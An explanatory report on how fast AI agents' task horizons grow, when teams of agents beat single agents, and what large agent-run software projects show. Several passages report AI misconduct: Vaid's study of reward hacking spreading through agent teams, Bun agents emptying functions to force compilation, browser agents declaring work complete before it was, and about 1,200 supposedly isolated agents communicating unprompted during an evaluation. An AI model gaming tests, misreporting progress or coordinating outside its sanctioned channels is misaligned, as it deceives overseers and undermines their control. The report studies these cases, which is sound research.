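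The choice of tasks also affects how fast growth appears. When METR changed its tasks in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. This widened the gap between old and new models, and the measured doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

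Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler posted on LessWrong on November 29, 2026 barely changed the doubling time but found the horizons much less certain. If the recorded times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

These results are compatible because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data can't test this. Those people would finish sooner than an average professional, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and the newest models would look worse. For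 example, the rise from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the long tasks take twice as long as recorded, the rise becomes 5.8 doublings, or one every 3.5 months.

Better timing can't fix a further problem with the vertical scale. In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer. Without one, the shape of the trend in doublings, whether straight or bent, doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily or speeding up. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, although they don't dispute the exponential trend in hours. Models passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so their underlying skill grew less than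 their horizons suggest. Later models have faced steeply rising difficulty, so the recent speed-up is probably larger when measured by difficulty than it looks on METR's chart.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do their researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

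The average combines very different results. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. An agent's success rate can therefore differ widely between kinds of work of similar length.

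A horizon of around two hours is far short of 27, largely because the tasks differ. METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic scorer, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation or on unwritten habits. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when someone judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

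OpenAI's agents started from a lower level, but they may be improving about as fast as those on METR's chart. With the curve from Kwa and colleagues and a slope of 0.8, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means that the horizon grew by a factor of

exp((ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.23/0.77)) / 0.8) ≈ 3.7

That is nearly two doublings in seven months, or one every 3.7 months. This is a rough calculation from two points, using a slope taken from other tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The true growth was faster if they gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and slower if they learned which requests agents handle well.

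In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion by looking at horizons at 80% success. Naam compares figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

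The gap is real, but the ratio of 133 overstates it. The 26.7 hours are Naam's estimate from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. A fifth of that is 5.4 hours, about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios were much closer, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for an analysis of data that nobody saved, for example. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, agents would need to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve with a slope of 0.8, this alone would cut the 80% horizon by more than half. It would reduce the 50% horizon much less, which may partly explain why OpenAI's results look so much better at 50%.

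The lower level mainly postpones the date at which agents might reach a threshold. On OpenAI's kind of work, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is 8.6 doublings short of the 80 hours Cotra describes. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would need 31 months to get there, compared with 14 months on METR's kind of work. They would need longer still if Naam is right that reliability is growing more slowly. Neither delay is evidence for or against a threshold at that level.

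### Measurements of one agent at a time

Both records have the same main limitation. Because METR leaves out work that people could easily split, its chart shows how large a piece a worker agent can handle. It gives little evidence of whether a manager agent can choose good pieces or join the results.

OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks are also about the size of a single piece. An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes researchers who often run several agents at once. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also said there that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, so the person may still be doing the manager's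 job.

The smoothness of METR's chart is therefore evidence against a sudden jump in what one agent can do, at least on tasks that take a human up to about a day. It isn't evidence against Cotra's on/off claim, which is about teams. If the best models had suddenly become able in October to divide a year-long project among a thousand copies, METR's figure of 27 hours and OpenAI's of 46% could both have stayed the same.

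## When does adding more agents help?

Researchers test whether a team of agents can do more than a single agent by giving both the same tasks. The team's results range from much better to much worse than the single agent's, and some of the gains come simply from using more computation.

### More agents or more computation?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports one of the best-known gains from adding agents. A manager agent running Claude Opus 4 started several worker agents, running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, to search the web in parallel. This team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the job among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

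But teams also use far more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% therefore doesn't show how much the team gained from dividing the work.

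In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens for questions that require combining several facts. They tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. With 100 tokens, which is almost too few to reason at all, pairs of debating agents averaged 37% and single agents 29%. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39%, debating pairs 38%, and teams that split the question into parallel parts 34%. With more tokens, a single agent was still the best or statistically tied with the best.

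They also offer a mathematical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that the team's last agent receives. If the team writes M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises, so a single agent that used its material perfectly would do at least as well as any team. Real agents overlook things in long or noisy material, and there Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up. The inequality also assumes that workers gather no new facts, whereas Anthropic's workers were searching the web.

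The company with a thousand copies is willing to spend more, so an equal budget is not quite the right comparison for it. It wants to know whether extra agents achieve more than the same money spent in other ways. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics processors and writing formal proofs. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and most agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost as one agent for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points.

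On the same task, teams of ten that shared a forum averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1. The teams also did better on seven of the other 11 tasks. Both groups used ten agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the agents told one another.

But this gain came from sharing discoveries rather than dividing the work. The teams had no manager or assigned roles, and they did worse when Wang and colleagues made one agent assign the work. That result counts against the argument that layers of managers could run a project of any size, although a small model trying to maximise one score is not a strong test of it.

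### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In one kind the workers never communicated, in another they reported to a manager, in a third they debated as equals, and in the fourth they had both a manager and debate. Single agents and teams had matching budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

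| Tasks | Success of one agent | Change with a team, from worst to best structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3%.

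In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall, and each step depended on the one before. When a team made the wall, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, which left only the third with useful work.

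In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps of a job depend on one another and found a similar pattern. Extra agents tended to help when the parts of a job were loosely connected, while a single agent often did better when they were tightly connected. Adding agents, or letting workers call workers of their own, did not reliably help.

Losses on a three-step Minecraft recipe are weak evidence of how teams of agents would do on a year-long software project. If Cotra is right that long projects divide better than short ones, these tests understate what teams could do on the projects that matter most to whether there is a threshold. But the tests show that agents often divide work they should leave whole.

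### Fresh memories and lost context

A single agent's working memory fills up as it works, which tends to make errors more likely. A new agent starts with a clear memory but knows only what the last one wrote down. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this trade-off with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. With c tokens in its memory, the agent gets a step right with probability

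e^(−g), where g = 0.002 + 0.000005 · c

In this illustration, the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A fresh agent then fails on about 1% of steps, and an agent on its hundredth transaction fails on 19%. Each handover requires a 300-token summary and has a 2% risk of losing something essential. The table shows the resulting chance of finishing without an error.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent after every five |
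|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen then measured how quickly a real model's accuracy fell and how much a handover hurt performance. They used these figures to predict that handovers would start to help at a depth of about ten transactions. They tested depths of 20, 50 and 100, and the relay did better each time, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction.

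How long a job must be before handovers help depends on the model. A model that makes better use of a full memory can do longer jobs alone, so adding agents helps only on jobs that are longer still. Better summaries have the opposite effect, making handovers useful on shorter jobs. General progress probably improves both skills, so it could make teams either more or less useful on a given job.

Handovers also fail when the manager doesn't know enough to give good instructions. Anthropic's early manager agents sent out briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. More detailed briefs helped, but a manager can't write a detailed brief about something it doesn't understand. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on questions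 about events from before and after a model's training data ended. Delegating didn't consistently improve accuracy, and could make it much worse when the manager lacked the relevant knowledge. In those cases, the same model did much better when it used the search tools itself.

A result from Jwalapuram and colleagues, cited by Anchan and Sen, suggests that much depends on how the task is divided. On a task with a lot of material to keep track of, GPT-5 scored 57.0 alone and 96.5 when human experts had decided how to divide it. Six automated ways of organising a team failed on the same task. GPT-5 could evidently do the parts, so it lacked a good way to divide the task.

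### How large can a team be?

Messages take up a growing share of the work as a team expands. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a large team therefore multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. The formula gives 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent actually took about seven. The figure for ten agents is only a rough guide, because the formula was fitted to smaller teams. On a fixed budget, each agent in a larger team has less left for its own share of the task.

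Several experiments found a best team size well below a hundred. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though this doesn't measure the quality of the result. *MECoBench* (2026) put one to five agents in simulated physical environments with a fixed total number of steps, and performance generally rose and then fell as the team grew. But teams handled tasks involving many objects better than single agents did.

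Wang and colleagues tested the largest single teams, with up to 100 agents on four of their tasks. On all four, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

Running separate teams and keeping the best result takes advantage of luck, but each added team helps less. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The company could split its thousand copies into a hundred teams of ten and keep the best shop. This would give it a better version of something ten agents can build, but wouldn't let it finish a project too large for ten agents.

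A larger project needs a structure that limits who talks to whom. If every agent can message every other, a thousand agents have 499,500 possible links, whereas a thousand workers under layers of managers, each directing ten others, need only 1,110. Communication therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of agents, provided the managers do their job well.

Identical agents may also add little because they reason in similar ways. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases this number reaches a limit, after which further agents contribute nothing new.

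### A million steps with the plan supplied

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes the division of work to an extreme. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

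MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. It gave each move to a new agent, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several copies of the agent answered independently, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

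If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the chance of completing s steps with a required lead of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

The next table uses this formula to find the lead that gives at least a 90% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

| Chance that a vote is right | Lead needed | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
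| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | – |

The effect of voting has a threshold at 50% accuracy per step. Above that, voting can make a task of any length succeed, and a longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. At 90%, for example, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of 11 votes instead of 8. At 50% or below, no number of votes is enough unless the wrong votes are split among different answers. A company with a limited budget would still see gradual change, because a model at 51% needs a hundred times as many votes as one at 60%.

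MAKER shows that a team can carry out a plan reliably, but not that it can make one. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy into every agent's instructions and decided in advance what counted as a step. They acknowledge this, and distinguish "execution" from "insights", the ideas and plans that guide an agent. The puzzle also avoids the usual trouble with handovers, since the next agent can get everything it needs to know from the positions of the disks.

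Voting on plans would be harder than voting on moves. Copies that choose the same move give identical answers, but two good designs for a shop's software may share hardly any code, so the system would have to judge which designs amount to the same thing. Voting also requires errors to be fairly independent. When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 steps twice, it never got a step wrong both times. On METR's longer tasks, models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so a vote among copies would confirm the mistake.

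Meyerson and colleagues have begun to use voting to decide how to divide a task. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split the problem in two and others voted on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising, but a multiplication is much easier to split correctly than a business project.

### Mistakes that pass between copies

In Kim and colleagues' tests, a manager agent that checked the workers' results limited the damage from errors. They estimated from records of the runs that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work as with a single agent when workers never communicated, and 4.4 times as much when workers had a manager. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

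Checking is less effective when agents copy one another's mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

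Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They had seen a way to pass the test, however it was labelled. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

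These experiments used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, but they show that a team of copies can behave very differently from what testing one copy alone would suggest. Because the copies share the same weaknesses, if one follows a bad example, most of the others probably will too. They also share the same strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a team made up only of its copies might have stopped the cheating at once.

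On a long project, a shared record can spread both real discoveries and tricks that only fool the tests. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time when they moved on to a new problem, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only written notes lowered the figure to 39%, but every handover loses context.

### Do better models gain more from teams?

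Several studies suggest that teams help less as single agents improve. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule was right for 94% of 16 combinations of models and tasks in software repair and command-line work. However, the interaction between single-agent success and team size was only suggestive after the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once, so the rule has weaker statistical support than its accuracy suggests.

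*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of managers and specialised workers on 166 office and research tasks, using eight recent models. Most of the open-source models did better and took fewer steps in a team, though usually at a higher cost. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse in a team and cost more. *AgentFugue* (2026) had up to four different models share their reasoning, and the weakest members gained more than ten points while the strongest gained only a few.

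Other evidence suggests the opposite. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored how reliably six models delegated work within the same scaffold. The two best scored 0.86 and 0.85, the next two 0.70 and 0.58, and the two fastest and cheapest between 0.42 and 0.45. The paper describes a "capability floor" below which delegation causes failures. But the scores are spread fairly evenly, so the floor looks more like a conventional cutoff than a jump in ability.

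A model that can delegate does not necessarily benefit from doing so. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started worker agents in 89% of its runs, but the scaffold that let it do so changed its score by less than a percentage point.

These findings are compatible, because the gain from a team on a fixed set of tasks must shrink as single agents approach a perfect score. A team can nearly triple a success rate of 35%, but it can raise a rate of 90% by a ninth at most. A fairer test gives stronger models harder tasks. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for it but still clearly beat separate agents on the hard ones. On any one task, the benefit of a team probably rises as models get better at cooperating and falls as they become able to do the task alone. The tasks on which teams help most therefore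 get harder as models improve.

These results don't show the benefit appearing suddenly at some level of capability. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that teams become vital "once intelligence reaches a threshold", but it supported this with a comparison to human societies and didn't say where the threshold lies. Kim and colleagues looked for an upward bend in performance as models became more capable and found a straight line. But their tasks were short, and most of their teams had four agents or fewer. None of these experiments involved projects nearly as long, or agents nearly as reliable, as those in Cotra's argument.

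## What have large projects run by AI agents shown?

In 2026, several companies gave teams of agents projects that would take people months or years. Agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a processor. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had agents write a web browser and later a database. Agents also translated two large programs into the programming language Rust. One was Bun, which developers use to run and test JavaScript code, and the other was the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. These projects are far larger than the tasks in controlled comparisons of single agents and teams, but almost everything known about the projects comes from engineers at companies that sell AI coding tools.

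| Project | Duration | Cost of the AI | What agents could check their work against |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Compiler test suites, later an existing compiler |
| Browser | About a week for the longest run | Trillions of tokens | Web standards, reference screenshots |
| Database | More than four hours | $1,339 to $10,565 per run | An 835-page manual |
| Bun | 11 days | About $165,000 | The old program and its tests |
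| Copilot software | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | The old program, automated tests |

### A compiler that grew by fixing failing tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in early 2026. Carlini set the goal, a compiler able to build the Linux kernel, and specified some of the design but not how to carry it out. The team had no manager agent. Each agent picked what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would take it.

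The tests largely determined how the agents divided the work. Carlini collected existing test suites for C compilers, and while hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was in effect one huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could look for bugs in different files.

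A person came up with this new way of dividing the work. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini also added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting code that did this. By Carlini's account, most of the human effort went into the tests and feedback around the agents.

The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most test suites, though the programs it produces run slowly. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC, because Linux limits the code for that stage to 32 kilobytes and the agents' version took up more than 60. Carlini tried hard to fix such shortcomings, but new features and repairs often broke something else. In the repair model, this happens when R, the number of new flaws per fix, gets close to 1.

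The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code. Lattner was generally impressed, but saw the project as automating implementation, which he thought made human design more important.

### A browser built by managers of managers

Cursor's engineer Wilson Lin tried several team designs before one worked. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts that a single agent soon lost track of the project and kept announcing success. He next tried agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file, but they spent so long waiting for access to it that 20 of them worked at the speed of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Carlini's agents were equals too, but the failing tests gave them a supply of small, separate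 jobs.

A later version put one lead agent in charge of planning, assigning, checking and merging the work. The agent paused at random, would not assign more than a few tasks and reported the work complete before it was. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once.

In the design that worked, manager agents direct other managers, much as in Cotra's argument. Each worker agent does one task on its own copy of the code and reports back to the manager that assigned the task. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. People could stop a run but not steer it.

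Layers of managers therefore kept a team working for a week without help. But people did a good deal of work between runs. Lin rewrote the instructions several times. For example, a vague request to implement web standards had led agents to work on obscure features. The first version also had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser. Lin blames the original specification for this, but a good human manager might have questioned it. The agents did show that they could recover from a serious setback. In a later run, they reorganised the whole program, which was badly broken at the time, and within days had brought it back towards working code.

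The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. The agents had switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because they hadn't finished building support for it. In a later report, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

It is also unclear how much of the result required a team. Willison (2026) describes a programmer who responded to Cursor's browser by building one with a single agent in three days. It could display ordinary web pages and had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how much a team has achieved, though the programmer directed the agent throughout, so the comparison doesn't show that one agent could have done it alone.

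### Translating programs that already work

Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust because mistakes in handling memory had caused many crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a plan to translate the program file by file, changing its behaviour as little as possible. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the new version, two looked for mistakes and another corrected them.

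Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year, or about 6,000 working hours in total. Spread evenly over the files, that is about four hours per file, well within the 27-hour time horizon of the best public models. The old program already defined each piece and how the pieces fitted together. This is consistent with Greenblatt's guess that the decomposed time horizon on such projects may be only a few days.

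Joining the pieces took most of the 11 days. The translated code produced about 16,000 errors when the agents first tried to compile it, and they needed several more days to get the tests to pass. Sumner watched the work for most of this time and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes after the full translation began, agents were undoing one another's changes. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents emptied the functions that caused errors.

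The new version passed every test on six platforms, but it had 19 known faults that the old one didn't. One came from a failed handover. An agent had set a temporary limit on the number of file names and left a note that a later phase would correct it, but none did. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some real projects reached it. The faults have since been fixed, and the new version is in everyday use. Willison (2026) found its version number inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

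GitHub rewrote its Copilot software more cautiously than Sumner, who replaced everything at once. It moved the program over in parts and kept releasing new versions along the way. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size, 800,000 lines of Rust, before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub made the changes in 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review), and people reviewed the code. That is about nine pull requests a week, averaging about 6,000 lines each.

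Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. Because people could catch a bad decision at every batch, the project is weaker evidence than the browser of what agents can do alone.

Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that to repeat Bun's success, another company would need a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the work will turn out.

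### How much did the specifications and tests supply?

All these projects started with a detailed description of what the finished program should do. The description helped agents plan, because it broke the goal into parts, and find errors, because they could compare their work with it. A company that asks its agents for "a better online shop" doesn't give them either kind of help.

Cursor's database experiment, from July 2026, tested how agents perform without a ready-made test suite. Lin gave agents the manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked them to build the program in Rust without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded the results on millions of hidden database queries. With Cursor's newest scaffold, the databases built by all four combinations of models eventually answered every query correctly.

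Agents can therefore work without existing tests if they have a good enough description of the program. But the description here was 835 pages long and covered almost everything the program should do, and few projects start with one that complete. SQLite's code is also public, so it was probably in the models' training data.

In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on the scaffold. Lin ran the old and new scaffolds with the same models. After four hours, the new one scored 73% to 85% on the hidden suite, and the old one scored 11% to 77%. The gap was widest with Grok 4.5, which Cursor describes as cost-efficient. Under the old scaffold, its agents made more than 70,000 conflicting changes in under two hours, at an accelerating rate, and Cursor paused the run. Under the new one, they made fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

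Much of the trouble came from poor division of labour. Managers that didn't know about each other had built three separate packages for the same part of the database. The new scaffold requires managers to settle shared design questions before they hand out work, and a neutral agent resolves conflicts between workers. Both runs used the same model, but the problems multiplied with the old scaffold and stayed under control with the new one. This looks like a threshold in the results, and someone who saw only those might have concluded that the model had suddenly learned to work in a team.

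Good tests are not always enough either. Greenblatt's agents did months of useful work on software projects, but Redwood Research reports that the same set-up was much less successful on an AI research task, where it made about as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to just over a week. The results were just as easy to check, but the task was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. A test only helps agents reject bad ideas, whereas an existing program or a detailed manual also describes what to build next.

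### A search whose plan is in dispute

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or almost 20,000 hours of agent time in total, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists use to edit genes. Searching a database is easy to divide among agents. Deciding what to look for and which results matter is harder, and how much of this the agents did is disputed.

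In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

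In its reply, Anthropic addressed the question of copying but not how far its biologists directed the search. If the agents chose the target themselves, they did some of the most difficult planning in any of these projects, but if the biologists chose it, the agents carried out a large but well-defined search. The choice is also hard to judge because, as of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

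### Coordination that nobody planned

People designed the teams in most of these projects, but agents can also start to coordinate without instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation without being asked to.

In a smaller example, an agent working on Cursor's browser handled a delay as an experienced engineer might well have done. It needed a JavaScript engine and knew that other agents were still writing one. As Lin recalled to Willison, it borrowed an existing engine so that it could carry on, intending the team's own engine to replace it later.

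These cases suggest that agents can coordinate even when their scaffold doesn't require it. But exchanging information and working around a delay are much easier than dividing a year-long project into sound pieces. A single evaluation also can't show whether the tendency to communicate appeared suddenly or had been growing from one model to the next.

### From one success to a success rate

A single finished project shows that agents can do something, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Suppose 20 companies each try a project on which agents have a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only successful companies publish their results, readers will probably hear of a success and may never learn about the 18 or so failures.

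In a footnote about its database experiment, Cursor reports that Lin had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than the GPT-5.5 in the published results. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents went into worse runaway spirals than any other model's, apparently because the model took instructions more literally. Cursor had no time to adapt the instructions, so it went back to GPT-5.5. A newer model can therefore do worse in a team whose scaffold suits an older one.

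These projects are also far from typical of how companies use agents. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in everyday business use completed ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Companies may have had people intervene early out of caution, so the figure doesn't measure what the agents could have done.

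Of these projects, the C compiler comes closest to showing whether the ability appeared suddenly, because Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Carlini writes that Opus 4.5 was the first to "cross a threshold", since its compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler still couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, produced a compiler that could compile Linux.

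Despite Carlini's choice of words, this could easily be gradual progress. Each model got further than the last, and even the best one left parts of the compiler unfinished. But a big jump in skill between two of the models could have produced the same three results. Carlini's account gives no success rate for any of them, so readers can't tell how much each model improved on the one before.

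## Do planning, dividing work and revising improve together?

A finished compiler or browser doesn't show which skill earlier agents lacked. If planning, dividing work and changing course improve together, agents should become able to run many kinds of project at about the same time, as a single threshold would imply. If one skill lags, agents should first become able to run projects that need little of it. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents are worst at changing course, especially when they have no test to check whether they are succeeding.

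### Two research projects from start to finish

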